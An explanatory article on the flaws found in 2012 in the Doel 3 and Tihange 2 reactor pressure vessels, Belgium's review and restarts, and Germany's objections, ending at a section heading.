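# The Doel 3 and Tihange 2 reactor restarts and the objections of Belgium's neighbours

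## The two reactors, the flaws in their vessels and the shutdowns of 2012 to 2015

Doel 3 and Tihange 2 were two of Belgium's seven commercial nuclear reactors. In the summer of 2012, ultrasonic inspections revealed thousands of small flaws in the steel of their pressure vessels, the thick containers that hold a reactor's core. Both reactors stayed off until their operator, Electrabel, persuaded the Belgian regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), that they were safe to run. FANC approved a restart in May 2013. Ten months later, new test results led Electrabel to stop both reactors again, and FANC approved a second restart in November 2015. Germany asked Belgium to switch the reactors off, and public bodies in Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg sued.

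Much of the argument was about the steel of the reactor vessels, and the rest was about who may decide whether a country restarts a halted activity when its worst accident would reach neighbouring countries. Governments could face the same question over AI if one of them let a halted AI activity resume while others objected.

### The two sites

Electrabel, part of the French group Engie, operated all seven Belgian reactors, four at Doel and three at Tihange. Together they supplied about 55 percent of the country's electricity (Dalton, 2015, *Electrabel Gets Go-Ahead To Restart Doel-3 And Tihange-2*). Work on Doel 3 and Tihange 2 began in 1975, and they joined the grid in 1982 and 1983. Belgium's nuclear phase-out law of 31 January 2003 gave each reactor forty years, so Doel 3 had to close by 1 October 2022 and Tihange 2 by 1 February 2023. Parliament set this limit nine years before anyone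 found the flaws, and neither reactor ran past its date.

Doel lies on the Scheldt, downstream of Antwerp and about 3 km from the Dutch border. Germany is some 115 km away and Luxembourg about 180 km. Tihange lies on the Meuse, upstream of Liège. In a straight line, it is just under 40 km from the nearest Dutch territory, about 45 km from Maastricht, just under 60 km from the German border, a little over 60 km from Aachen and about 65 km from Luxembourg. Press figures for such distances can be imprecise. *Doel-3 Shut Down After Discovery Of Possible Cracks* (Dalton, 2012) put Doel 25 km north of Antwerp, but the straight-line distance to the city centre is nearer 15 km. The Netherlands is the closest neighbour to both sites, and Tihange is the main concern for Germany and Luxembourg because it is much closer to them than Doel.

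Doel 1 and Doel 2, older reactors on the Doel site, are the subject of a separate legal dispute over a Belgian decision to extend their working lives. That dispute does not involve the vessel flaws.

### What the reactor pressure vessel does

Doel 3 and Tihange 2 are pressurised-water reactors, which heat water to about 290°C and hold it at roughly 140 times atmospheric pressure so that it does not boil. The vessel contains the fuel and this water. It is one of several barriers that keep radioactive material out of the environment, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on Reactor Pressure Vessel Issues*. At Doel 3 the vessel wall is about 20 cm thick, with a thin steel cladding on the inside, and is made of forged rings welded one on top of another. Two of these rings, the upper and lower core shells, surround the fuel.

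Reactor designers mostly assume that a part will break and plan for it. Belgian plants follow American codes, and the American rules (as hosted by CustomsMobile) define a loss-of-coolant accident as a leak of any size up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. Emergency pumps can cope with such a leak by refilling the vessel and keeping the fuel under water, but they can't refill the vessel if it splits.

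Designers leave a burst reactor pressure vessel off the list of accidents that the safety systems must handle. The engineering handbook *Nuclear Safety* explains that no such vessel had ruptured in the 45 years of civil nuclear power before it was written, and that engineers judged it practicable to prevent ruptures through design, construction and operation. It adds that a burst without measures to limit its effects could easily be as severe as the Chernobyl accident. In its provisional report (2013), FANC described the vessel as "an essential and irreplaceable component". Operators can replace the lid, and the NRC counts about 40 American pressurised-water reactors with a new one, but nobody replaces the vessel itself.

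So the safety of the vessel rests on evidence that it will not fail, and nearly all of that evidence concerns the steel.

### What the inspectors found in 2012

Electrabel shut Doel 3 down on 2 June 2012 for its ten-year inspection, as Davis (2012) reported in *Doel-3 in Belgium reports possible pressure vessel flaw*. The inspection included a check, new to Belgium, that Belgian plants had planned because the vessel at Tricastin in France had cracks just beneath its cladding. Inspectors used ultrasound to scan the first 25 mm of the Doel 3 vessel wall over the full height of the core. They found no cracks of the Tricastin kind but recorded 158 echoes of another sort, which their method could neither size nor explain. In July they scanned the whole thickness of the wall.

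That second scan found 7,776 indications in the lower core shell and 931 in the upper one, according to FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessel of Doel 3* (2012). Most lay between 30 mm from the inner surface and the middle of the wall. They were roughly round and averaged 10 to 14 mm across, with some above 20 mm. The first scan had shown up to 40 per litre of steel. The same inspection in September found fewer indications at Tihange 2, whose vessel has the same design and makers. Electrabel's *Safety Case 2015* (2015) gives slightly lower 2012 figures for Doel 3, with 7,205 in the lower shell and 857 in the upper. For Tihange 2 it gives 1,931 in the upper core shell and 80 in the lower.

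The word "indication" comes from the engineering code that Belgium applies. An indication is a signal that may point to a flaw, which is an imperfection that an inspection can detect. A defect is a flaw so bad that the part must be rejected under the code. Most of the later argument was about whether the flaws in the two vessels were defects. Electrabel also objected, on its web page *Hydrogen inclusions*, that the media had wrongly called the flaws cracks.

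The flaws are "quasi-laminar", meaning that they lie almost parallel to the vessel's inner and outer surfaces. Pressure inside a vessel stretches the wall along its surface, so it tends to pull open a crack that runs through the thickness but has little effect on one that lies flat. World Nuclear News, in *Safety checks on reactor vessels*, quoted FANC's early view that such flaws were "theoretically not dangerous" because they normally carry no stress. It took three years of calculation to settle, to FANC's satisfaction, how far the theory holds for thousands of flaws close together, some slightly tilted. Some critics never considered the question settled.

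### How hydrogen flakes form

FANC and its expert groups concluded that the flaws were most likely hydrogen flakes, which are small internal cracks that hydrogen causes in forged steel. Molten steel contains some dissolved hydrogen, and as a large ingot solidifies, carbon and other elements collect unevenly and form enriched zones. Forging stretches the thinner streaks within these zones into ghost lines. As the forging cools after heat treatment, hydrogen moves through the steel and gathers in the enriched zones. If enough gathers there, it opens flat cracks, typically 4 to 14 mm across. The cracks lie flat because forging has already stretched the streaks in which they form.

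Steelmakers have known for decades that they can prevent this by keeping the hydrogen content low, holding the forging at high temperature for a long time and adding a treatment that drives the hydrogen out. The German firm Krupp supplied the steel for the two vessels, and a Dutch shipyard, the Rotterdamsche Droogdok Maatschappij (RDM), forged the core shells. FANC found no trace of a hydrogen-removal treatment at RDM in the Doel 3 records. The yard has since gone bankrupt and some of its papers are missing, so the lack of a record does not prove that it skipped the treatment, although skipping it would fit the ultrasound findings.

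Electrabel found that, unexpectedly, the rings with stronger enrichment did not hold more flakes. It estimated enrichment with a formula based on the chemistry of the steel. The Doel 3 lower core shell, with by far the most flakes, had the weakest enrichment of the six rings compared, while a Tihange 2 ring with the strongest enrichment had no flakes. A ranking by ingot size and by sulphur and hydrogen content matched the counts much better.

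The diagnosis of hydrogen flakes remains an inference, because confirming it would require cutting a piece out of a core shell, which would destroy the vessel. Electrabel and the laboratories working for it instead studied VB395, a French steam-generator forging that contains hydrogen flakes and that the manufacturer, Areva, had rejected. They could cut through the flakes in this forging and measure them. The 152 flakes measured were tilted from the surface by about 4 degrees on average and 15 degrees at most.

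If the flakes date from the 1970s, the manufacturing inspections should have found them, because they covered the body of the rings. Routine inspections since 1982 could not have done so, because they cover only the welds and the steel next to them. For the Doel 3 upper core shell, the first manufacturing inspection recorded a large zone of acceptable indications, an intermediate one did not detect the zone, and the last recorded 12 acceptable flaws. For the lower core shell, which turned out to have thousands of flaws, only the final record survives, and it shows none.

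Electrabel pointed out that the 2012 equipment was more sensitive and worked from the inner surface, and argued that the code of the 1970s would not necessarily have rejected the shells. *Doel 3* (2013), by the International Expert Review Board that FANC convened, did not accept sensitivity as an explanation. The board wrote that ultrasonic equipment of the 1970s should have been able to detect such indications, and that inspectors of the time had rejected other rings, such as the transition rings, for hydrogen flakes. It called the discrepancy unresolved but considered hydrogen flakes the most likely explanation. It thought the flakes were old rather than growing because, after thirty years of operation, they were still round and still followed the enriched streaks, as flakes do in steel that has never been in a reactor.

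### What neutron radiation does to steel

Warm steel is tough, so it stretches before it tears, and a small crack in it tends not to grow. When the same steel is cold enough, it is brittle, and a crack can spread through it suddenly. Engineers use a reference temperature to mark roughly where the steel changes from tough to brittle. Below that temperature, its fracture toughness, or resistance to crack growth, drops.

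Neutrons from the core hit atoms in the vessel wall and, over the years, raise the temperature below which the steel is brittle. The steel also becomes harder. This effect, called irradiation embrittlement, is strongest in the part of the vessel closest to the fuel, where nearly all the flakes in both Belgian vessels lie. Copper in the steel makes it worse, but the steel of Doel 3 and Tihange 2 contains little copper, which counted in their favour.

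Embrittlement matters most in an accident called pressurised thermal shock, when cold water enters a hot vessel that is still under pressure. The inner face of the wall cools, but the hot steel behind it keeps it from shrinking, so it comes under strong tension just when it is coldest. If the steel is brittle and has a large enough flaw in the wrong place, a crack could run through the whole wall. The NRC considers it very improbable that a severe shock, brittle steel and such a flaw would occur together, and adds in *Item A-49* that a severe event of this kind would take several equipment failures as well as operator error.

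Operators normally track embrittlement by testing samples of their own vessel steel. At Doel 3 and Tihange 2, the makers had taken these samples far from the enriched zones, so none contained flakes. No one had direct evidence of how the flaked steel in these two vessels aged under radiation, so the evidence had to come from VB395 instead.

### Who does what in Belgium

Belgian practice puts the burden of proof on the operator, so Electrabel had to write a safety case for each reactor. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe to run. Two sister companies in the Engie group, Laborelec and Tractebel Engineering, helped, as did outside laboratories in Belgium, France, Finland and Japan. Belgian rules also required Electrabel's own Nuclear Safety Department to review the safety cases separately.

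FANC, an independent public agency, judges the safety case and decides. It relies on Bel V, its technical subsidiary, to inspect the nuclear plants and assess safety cases. It also relies on AIB-Vinçotte, a company that serves as the authorised inspection agency required by the engineering code, to check whether inspection methods find and size flaws as they should. FANC stressed in May 2013 that this check was AIB-Vinçotte's responsibility, so the agency relied on a contractor's judgement of how well Electrabel had measured the flakes. A Scientific Council also advises FANC. For this case the agency added panels of outside experts and, in 2015, the American Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

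FANC treated foreign regulators as colleagues, and on 16 August 2012 it held a briefing in Brussels for experts from eight countries, including the Netherlands and Germany. Luxembourg, which has no reactors, was not among the countries listed. Other countries had a direct interest because RDM had made as many as 21 reactor pressure vessels around the world. Willy De Roovere, then FANC's director general, told the press that day, in the statement *Doel 3* (2012), that the meeting was meant to give information, not to decide the reactor's future.

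### From the first shutdown to the second restart

No one had to order either reactor to stop in 2012, because Doel 3 was already off for its ten-year inspection and Tihange 2 shut down on 16 August for a planned outage. The key decision was to keep both off, with their fuel unloaded, until Electrabel had made its case to FANC. Electrabel later claimed that it had decided to stop the stations itself, which fits the events of 2014 better than those of 2012.

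Electrabel filed the two safety cases on 5 December 2012 and hoped to restart in January, according to Greens/EFA's *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in Belgian Nuclear Plants Doel-3 and Tihange-2* (2013), a report for the Green group in the European Parliament. FANC did not agree to that date. In its provisional report of 30 January 2013, FANC saw no need for a definitive shutdown, as Electrabel (2013) noted, but it set requirements that Electrabel had to meet before any restart, including further tests on flaked steel and a trial of each vessel under pressure. Other requirements could wait until the next refuelling outage, including formal proof that the ultrasonic method worked on hydrogen flakes and tests of how flaked steel behaves after irradiation.

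FANC approved Electrabel's plan of work on 7 February, three days after receiving it. Electrabel delivered its answers in April, FANC authorised the restart on 17 May, and both reactors were running again in June 2013. Two of the most important tests were still under way when the reactors restarted.

In February 2014, trials on a block of VB395 suggested that the 2012 inspection had undersized many flakes. In March, the first irradiated samples of VB395 were more brittle than the safety case had allowed for. Electrabel stopped both reactors that month, ahead of refuelling outages due in April and May. (A table in FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels of Doel 3 and Tihange* (2015) dates the second shutdown to February, but the report's text and Electrabel's account both give March.) Electrabel lost a few weeks of operation at most by bringing the outages forward, but the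 reactors then stayed off for 21 months.

This time FANC reviewed the case in two stages. From September 2014 it examined only whether Electrabel's method of proof was acceptable, and it would review the safety cases only if it accepted that method. FANC accepted the method in July 2015, and Electrabel filed new safety cases on 17 July and final versions on 28 October. FANC's evaluation is dated 12 November. On 17 November the agency announced that both reactors could run until the end of their forty-year operating lives, saying that the vessels' safety margins were sufficient. Electrabel expected about four weeks of preparatory work, as World Nuclear News reported in *Electrabel prepares restart of Doel 3 and Tihange 2*, and both reactors returned to service in December 2015.

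Between June 2012 and December 2015 Doel 3 had run for about nine months. The second approval gave each reactor roughly seven more years.

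## The Belgian regulator's case for restart

FANC argued that the two vessels would hold by a wide margin until the reactors were forty years old, despite the flakes in their steel. It did not claim that the vessels were as good as they should have been. Its technical subsidiary, Bel V, in *Quasi-laminar flaw indications* (2015), called the flakes a "major deviation" from the rule that a reactor vessel must have the best steel that industry can offer, and added that nothing could restore the missing quality.

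The regulator argued that in every accident the design covers, the load on even the worst flake would stay well below the level at which the flake would start to grow. Inspectors had located the flakes and measured them with a method that tended to overstate their size. Electrabel had set a limit on how brittle the steel could become by the end of the reactors' lives, allowing for the bad results from VB395. The flakes also lie almost parallel to the vessel wall, so neither pressure nor sudden cooling does much to pull them open.

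The direction of a flake strongly affects how much of the stress opens it. If a flat crack is tilted by an angle θ from the direction of the pull, the share of the stress that opens it is sin²θ, and the share that slides its faces past each other is sin θ × cos θ. At 4 degrees, the average tilt of the flakes measured in VB395, these shares are about 0.5 percent and 7 percent. At 15 degrees, the largest tilt, they are about 7 percent and 25 percent. The formulas treat each crack as if it were alone, but nearby flakes change the stress around one another, so Electrabel needed much more than this calculation to make its case.

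The low loads also leave room for errors elsewhere in the argument. A flake that carries only a small part of the load it could bear would not grow even if it were somewhat larger than the inspectors thought or the steel around it were somewhat more brittle. To refute the case, a critic had to find a large error or some way for the flakes to join and extend through the wall.

### What FANC required in 2013

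In January 2013 FANC set 16 requirements, and Electrabel had to meet 11 of them before a restart. Six of the 11 concerned the ultrasonic inspection, for example whether it could detect flakes hidden behind other flakes. Two concerned the steel and three the strength of the vessel as a whole. Electrabel could leave the other five until the refuelling outages due in spring 2014: full validation of the ultrasonic method, a repeat inspection of both vessels, tests on irradiated steel with flakes, a study of the steel's properties at a very small scale and a study of the effect of long exposure to heat.

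Electrabel could not rule out that the 2012 inspection had missed some steeply tilted flakes, so it added hypothetical ones to its calculation. It used simulations to determine which flakes, tilted by up to 20 degrees, the inspection would have missed. It then placed such flakes at random in the parts of the wall with the most real ones, repeated this many times and recalculated the vessel's strength. Bel V agreed that the extra flakes should make no significant difference.

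Other tests checked the calculation method against real steel. Electrabel cut two bars from VB395, cooled them to −130°C and bent them until they broke. They broke at loads well above what the method had predicted, which is evidence that the method errs on the safe side. Electrabel also pulled apart four round bars, 25 mm in diameter, with flakes tilted at 20 degrees. It tested two at −80°C and two at room temperature. The bars at room temperature carried the expected load and stretched by more than 5 percent, but they broke mostly by cleavage, the sudden kind of fracture typical of brittle steel. FANC accepted the results for restart, while Bel V kept its reservations until it could see a similar test at about 100°C. FANC closed that point only in August 2015.

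FANC attached follow-up work to six of the 11 requirements that it treated as met. Some of this work was minor. At Doel 3, four brackets welded to the inside of the lower core shell blocked the ultrasonic probe from a small area of the steel, and Electrabel argued that the brackets would protect any flake behind them. AIB-Vinçotte, the inspection company, accepted this for the restart but wanted the area inspected at the next outage. Electrabel inspected it in May 2014 and found nothing.

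### The load test

FANC also required Electrabel to test each vessel above its recent operating pressure. To pass, a vessel had to show no new cracks and no growth of existing ones. Electrabel raised the pressure to 178.3 bar at Tihange 2 and 177.4 bar at Doel 3, more than 110 percent of the highest pressure in the last operating cycles. During the tests, sensors monitored the steel for acoustic emission, the sound that a growing crack gives off. They detected nothing that called for further investigation, and Mistras Group, a specialist firm that reviewed the recordings, agreed. Ultrasonic scans after the tests, covering both core shells at Doel 3 and the upper one at Tihange 2, matched the 2012 scans in the number of flaws, their size and the strength of their echoes.

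FANC wrote that the pressure test was meant to show that the vessels held no unexpected condition, not to validate the calculations. Pressure stretches the wall along the flakes, which is the load that affects them least. The test did not reproduce sudden cooling under pressure, which is harder on a vessel. Passing it was therefore good evidence against a gross defect, such as flakes that had already linked up across the wall, but weak evidence about how the vessels would behave in an accident. AIB-Vinçotte also wanted more proof that the acoustic method worked. FANC closed that question in April 2014, when both reactors were already shut down again.

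### A restart that later tests could reopen

The 2013 approval limited how Electrabel could run the reactors. Electrabel reduced the rate at which operators could heat and cool the vessels, and gave them extra simulator training. At Doel 3 it kept the emergency cooling water at 30°C, so that an injection would chill the vessel wall less. FANC required a new scan of the vessel after any severe event, such as an injection of emergency water at power, before the reactor could restart. Electrabel also had to scan the full thickness of both vessels at the end of the first operating cycle.

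The five deferred requirements mattered more, because they made the approval provisional. In December 2012, Electrabel's own Nuclear Safety Department (SCP, from its French initials) had similarly advised the company to test steel with flakes before the next refuelling outage and to repeat the ultrasonic inspection during it, as SCP's *Doel 3 Reactor Pressure Vessel Assessment* (2015) recounts. In February and March 2014 two of the deferred tests went badly, and Electrabel stopped both reactors. Bel V later wrote that the results had invalidated the 2012 assessment.

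This history supports the design of the approval. FANC required Electrabel to keep testing its own assumptions after the restart, and the results led to the reactors' shutdown within nine months. But FANC seems to have chosen poorly which tests to defer. In May 2013 it accepted a flat allowance of 50°C as conservative for any extra brittleness in the flaked steel, although nobody had yet irradiated such steel and tested it. It also accepted the sizes of the flaws before Electrabel had fully proved the method used to measure them. The safety case depended on both, and the reactors ran on it for nine months before it failed its first checks.

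Electrabel, not FANC, decided to stop the reactors. FANC's conditions set a deadline for the deferred tests but did not specify in advance which results would require a shutdown.

### The two-step review of 2014 and 2015

FANC reviewed Electrabel's method before its calculations. FANC's new International Review Board met in November 2014, and on 5 December FANC sent Electrabel 26 requirements and 14 suggestions. Electrabel replied with a technical note on 14 April 2015, and the board met again the following week. On 4 June FANC withheld approval on one point, the properties of the steel before irradiation, and on 17 July it finished reviewing the method.

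The two steps were not fully separate. The summary of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2* shows that Electrabel's April 2015 note already contained the main results of the calculation, so FANC judged the method after Electrabel had reported a comfortable outcome from it. FANC also closed the first step based on a preliminary report from the board, whose final report came out on 28 August.

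Each reviewer had a different task:

| Reviewer | Members | Task | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | Electrabel staff, with Sandia National Laboratories and two British professors | Both steps, from inside the company | November 2015 |
| Bel V | FANC's technical subsidiary | Both steps, including the calculations | 5 November 2015 |
| AIB-Vinçotte | Authorised inspection agency | Both steps, above all the ultrasonic method and compliance with the engineering code | November 2015 |
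| International Review Board | Nine experts from seven countries | First step only: the formulas that predict embrittlement | 28 August 2015 |
| National Scientific Expert Group | Four Belgian professors | Second step: whether hydrogen from the reactor's water could make the flakes grow | September 2015 |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | US government laboratory | Second step: everything except the ultrasonic inspection | 11 November 2015 |

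The best-known panel had the narrowest brief. FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) states that the board advised on "a very limited and specific part" of the method, unlike the panel of 2012 and 2013, which had assessed the whole safety case. The board as a body did not examine whether the vessels were safe to run.

The Belgian professors examined a public argument by two other academics, Walter Bogaerts of Leuven and Digby Macdonald of Berkeley, that the flakes could grow in service. FANC's Scientific Council asked for an inquiry, and the professors heard both men and took reports from three outside specialists, two of whom Bogaerts had recommended. This was a fair way to handle a critic, but the inquiry covered only one of the questions in dispute.

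### How independent the reviewers were

FANC described Oak Ridge's advice as "fully independent", but acknowledged in a footnote to the same evaluation that the laboratory had worked for Electrabel in 2012 and 2013. Electrabel had commissioned it to estimate the probability that the vessels would fail, to supplement Electrabel's first safety case. FANC argued that Belgian regulators do not usually rely on such estimates and that the 2015 work was different because it used fixed worst-case inputs instead of probabilities. Oak Ridge was therefore not reviewing its own calculations, but it had recently worked for the company whose case it was reviewing.

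A second footnote concerns Kim Wallin, a Finnish member of the International Review Board. FANC writes in the main text that no board member had any connection with Electrabel. Wallin worked for VTT, a Finnish research centre that Electrabel had hired for mechanical tests, and FANC said it had made sure that he took no part in them. That precaution deals with the most direct conflict of interest, but the claim that no member had any connection is still too strong.

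The review groups also overlapped. Randy Nanstad of Oak Ridge sat on the board that judged the embrittlement formulas, and FANC described him as the bridge between the two reviews. William Server, another board member, came from ATI Consulting, an American firm listed alongside the laboratory in the Oak Ridge report's catalogue record. Thomas Pardoen of Louvain sat on both the board and the Belgian professors' group. Some overlap is hard to avoid with so few specialists in the field, but it means the six favourable reports were not fully independent of one another.

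Every reviewer worked from Electrabel's measurements. Oak Ridge ran its own calculations, but on a list of flaws that Electrabel had drawn up, and its brief did not cover the inspection that produced the list. On many points FANC reported AIB-Vinçotte's conclusion as agreement with a passage from Electrabel's safety case. SCP's approval should carry limited weight because in April 2013, 11 months before the tests that undid the safety case, it had given Electrabel "a positive advice without recommendations".

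Oak Ridge also had little time. It began in September 2015, received Electrabel's final safety cases at the end of October and reported on 11 November, one day before the date on FANC's evaluation. FANC had asked it to list mistakes, unjustified aspects and lightly justified aspects, and Oak Ridge reported none of these. But it also noted in the report that Electrabel had not substantiated its assumption that the vessels would become brittle in the way VB395 had, although it thought the assumption very conservative.

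The independent part of the review was therefore strongest on the calculation and weakest on its input data, but this does not suggest that the reviewers were wrong.

### The calculation for each flaw

Electrabel followed Section XI of the American engineering code, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which contains the rules for judging flaws in plants already in service. The test compares two quantities. One is the stress intensity, K, which expresses how severely a load acts on the tip of a crack. It rises with the stress and with the square root of the crack's size. The other is the steel's fracture toughness, which is the value of K at which a crack would start to run. A flaw passes if

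K < fracture toughness ÷ safety factor

The safety factor for normal operation is √10, or about 3.2. A crack's acceptable size is the diameter at which it would just reach this limit.

Flakes close together can act as one larger crack, so Electrabel first wrote "proximity rules" for deciding which flakes to combine. It drew a box around each flake or group and replaced the contents with a single circular crack, the largest that fitted the box, tilted to match. This is pessimistic for a cluster of small flakes because it ignores the sound steel between them.

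The next step was a screening rule stricter than the code's, under which a crack passed only if its diameter was less than half the acceptable size. More than 99.75 percent of the flaws and groups passed. Oak Ridge counted 37 that did not, and Electrabel analysed these again with three-dimensional computer models that represented the cracks more realistically. In these models, the worst flaw at Doel 3 had a diameter 0.32 times the acceptable size. Since K rises roughly with the square root of size, that flaw would reach about 57 percent of the permitted K. The margin is therefore smaller than 0.32 suggests, but it comes on top of the code's safety factor.

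As steel gets colder or more irradiated, its toughness falls only as far as a minimum called the lower shelf. In Electrabel's safety case for Doel 3, K was below that minimum for every flake. For all but 11 flakes in the two vessels, K was also below the minimum divided by the safety factor, so those flakes would pass the test however brittle the steel became. The other 11 would also pass unless the steel turned brittle at a temperature at least 80°C higher than Electrabel had calculated.

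If this is right, the argument over embrittlement has little bearing on whether a flake would start to grow. That depends instead on the size and tilt of the flakes and on the absence of links between them. Bel V therefore gave great weight to scans with angled probes, which had found no such links.

### Oak Ridge's check

Oak Ridge repeated the screening with its own software and found that 99.97 percent of the flaws passed. Four failed, all in simulated loss-of-coolant accidents. FANC cited the 99.97 percent alongside Electrabel's 99.75 percent as confirmation, but the two screenings used different rules. Oak Ridge used the full acceptable size from a later edition of the code, while Electrabel allowed only half of the acceptable size. The higher figure mostly reflects the looser rule, so it is not evidence that Electrabel had overstated the danger of the flaws. The comparison is still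 useful because a second team, with different software, also found very few flaws that needed a closer look.

One of these was flaw 1660, which lies close to the boundary between the vessel's steel and its inner cladding. It failed both Electrabel's screening and that of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. When Oak Ridge modelled it in three dimensions as a single realistic crack, it passed, and the result agreed well with Electrabel's. Oak Ridge was "not persuaded" that it needed to repeat the exercise for any other flaw. The detailed analysis of the other 36 therefore rests on Electrabel's work, supported by this one successful check.

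The sources give different totals for the flaws, though both fit the percentages. Oak Ridge's published summary gives 16,196, while FANC quoted the laboratory as writing 18,000.

### Bursting and sudden cooling

A vessel can also fail without a running crack if too little steel remains between the flakes to hold the pressure. The construction rules in Section III of the ASME code require the calculated collapse pressure to be more than 1.5 times the design pressure. Electrabel found that both vessels met this requirement with the worst arrangement of flakes, and that the flakes lowered the collapse pressure only slightly. Bel V agreed but remarked that the flakes had used up part of the available margin. Oak Ridge found the calculation reasonable but did not repeat it.

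A separate American rule on pressurised thermal shock limits the forged rings' reference temperature for brittleness to 132°C at the end of the reactor's life. Electrabel calculated 115.2°C for Doel 3 and 116.3°C for Tihange 2, so the margin was only 16 or 17°C. The much larger figure of 80°C quoted for the worst flakes is the extra embrittlement that those particular flakes could tolerate, whereas 132°C is a general limit for any vessel. A vessel that exceeds it needs a fuller assessment but is not bound to fail. Still, readers could not tell from the phrase "ample margin", which FANC and Oak Ridge both used, that the reactors were this close to one of the official limits.

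### A code written for other flaws

FANC admitted in 2013 that the code used for these calculations did not directly fit the problem. Section XI is meant for flaws that develop while a plant is running, not for large numbers of interacting flaws in the body of the steel. FANC treated the code as a reference and asked for separate proof of the parts that went beyond it, such as the rules for grouping flaws. Bel V wrote in 2015 that no standard procedure existed for a first-of-a-kind problem and that Electrabel therefore had to err on the safe side at every step. Extra caution in one step could not make up for too little in another. Bel V concluded that the analysis as a whole was cautious enough, though it had found "some potential lacks of conservatism".

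By 2015 FANC could better answer whether the ASME code suited these flaws. ASME had added a supplement, Code Case N-848, with rules for almost flat flaws, and Oak Ridge argued that the code now supported Electrabel's method. But the supplement incorporated much of that method, and Oak Ridge used it for its own screening. Electrabel's and Oak Ridge's calculations therefore used independent software but did not group flakes independently, so an error in the grouping rules would have affected both. However, Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the rules for SCP, and Bel V discussed them with Electrabel at length before accepting them for these two vessels only.

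Bel V's conclusion had also become more careful, and it rested on better evidence. In January 2013 it had found that the flakes had no significant effect on the level of safety expected of the vessels when they were new. In 2015 it recognised that flakes increase the risk of a vessel failing, but judged the increase acceptable because the loads on them were so low.

### The terms of the 2015 approval

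FANC authorised both reactors to run until they were 40 years old. Belgian law already set that limit, and Electrabel had calculated the radiation dose to the steel for 38 years of operation within a 40-year life, so a longer life would have needed a new safety case. FANC also warned against applying its conclusions to other reactors with similar flaws without further examination.

The main condition was that Electrabel scan the whole thickness of the core shells again, with the improved ultrasonic method, at the end of the next operating cycle and at least every three years after that. AIB-Vinçotte had asked for the first scan within 18 months of the restart. FANC considered growth of the flakes unlikely and had seen none between the scans of 2012 and 2014, but it acknowledged that the reactors had run too briefly between those scans to prove this.

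## Germany's case for switching the reactors off until more tests were done

German experts studied the safety cases that FANC had approved and accepted most of them, but not that Electrabel had proved the vessels safe in an accident. In April 2016 Germany's environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, asked Belgium to take both reactors off the grid until further tests were done. Belgium refused the same day.

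The experts belonged to the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK), an independent body that advises the German environment ministry. FANC did not need their agreement, and the RSK had seen only part of the evidence.

### Fifteen questions

In December 2015, a month after FANC approved the second restart, an RSK committee on pressure vessels and materials reviewed the published files. It found FANC's reasoning coherent and plausible overall, but could not check some steps because they relied on unpublished results. The committee wrote 15 questions about these gaps, which the ministry gave to FANC at a workshop in Brussels on 11 and 12 January 2016.

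The environment ministry later reported the Belgian answers to a parliamentary committee (BMUB, 2016). German experts had asked how to check the estimate of the steel's brittleness after irradiation. The Belgians thought the estimate cautious enough, but said a real check would mean cutting steel out of the vessels. They also confirmed that Electrabel had not calculated the vessels' collapse load with a method that accounts for the behaviour of cracks.

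Tests could not have settled another disagreement, over whether an operator could use extra analysis to make up for a vessel that had fallen short of the required quality from the start. The Belgians said it could if the analysis showed sufficient margins, and that engineers regularly judge substandard components this way. The ministry commented that this contradicted its own understanding of how to judge the safety of a nuclear plant.

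Hendricks did not yet ask for a shutdown. On 1 February she and the Belgian interior minister, Jan Jambon, met and set up a joint working group on nuclear safety. AFP's headline was *Germany reassured "for now" over Belgian nuclear plants* (2016). That month BMUB (2016) wrote that neither it nor the RSK could reach a final judgement, because only FANC had all the documents. FANC sent written answers on 19 February, but on 17 March the RSK committee still could not confirm that the proof was sound. Part of the German doubt therefore came from limited access to the evidence and had little to do with the steel itself.

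The working group held its first meeting on 5 and 6 April. The German side included members of the RSK committee and officials from North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate, the two German states that border Belgium. FANC attended with Bel V, AIB-Vinçotte and the Belgian crisis centre. According to BMUB, the two sides largely agreed on what was uncertain and on how little testing supported some of the methods, but disagreed about how much this weakened the safety case. FANC announced a programme of further experiments, some destructive. After the meeting, the RSK committee limited its reservations to the calculation methods.

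### What the RSK accepted and what it could not confirm

The full commission adopted a three-page provisional assessment on 13 April. The commission accepted that the flaws were probably hydrogen flakes and that the ultrasonic inspections had found most of them. It could largely follow how Electrabel had worked out the steel's properties, and it noted that the allowances for extra brittleness took account of the uncertainties. It concluded that there was no reason to expect the vessel wall to fail in normal operation.

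For accidents, however, the RSK could not verify that the vessels would actually have the margins that the rules required and that Electrabel had calculated. It concluded that there were no concrete signs that the margins were used up, but that it could not confirm that the vessels reliably kept them. Both governments later relied on these conclusions.

The ministry's English press release has "eroded" where the German text has "used up" (*aufgezehrt*). The translation makes the first sentence more reassuring, because a margin can be eroded without being used up.

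The ministry set out four open points in an annex, *Offene Fragen zum Integritätsnachweis der Reaktordruckbehälter der Kernkraftwerke Doel-3 und Tihange-2*. The most important was Electrabel's practice of replacing a cluster of flakes with one larger crack. The RSK wanted proof that this single crack was always at least as dangerous as the cluster. The calculation also treated the steel as equally strong in every direction, although the steel in the enriched zones is not. It did not model small links between flakes that ultrasound might miss. In January the Belgians had said their scans could detect links of about 2 to 4 mm and had found none, and that the single crack would cover any smaller ones. The ministry replied that nobody had checked this, either in theory or by experiment.

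Electrabel assumed that the cold water emergency pumps inject after a pipe breaks would cool the vessel evenly all the way round. The Germans expected the water to run down the wall in streaks, and cited research showing that streaks can put a heavier load on some flaws near the surface. They also pointed out that welding the cladding onto the vessel leaves the steel beneath it under tension. The University of Stuttgart had measured up to 200 megapascals of this tension on original vessel parts, even after heat treatment, and Electrabel had not studied its effect on clusters of flakes. Finally, they objected that the collapse calculation followed a rule written for vessels without cracks.

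To close these gaps, the RSK asked for more calculations and experiments. Above all, it wanted experimental proof that the single-crack method was conservative enough for an accident, when pressure and sudden cooling stretch the wall in several directions at once.

### Why two bending tests were not enough

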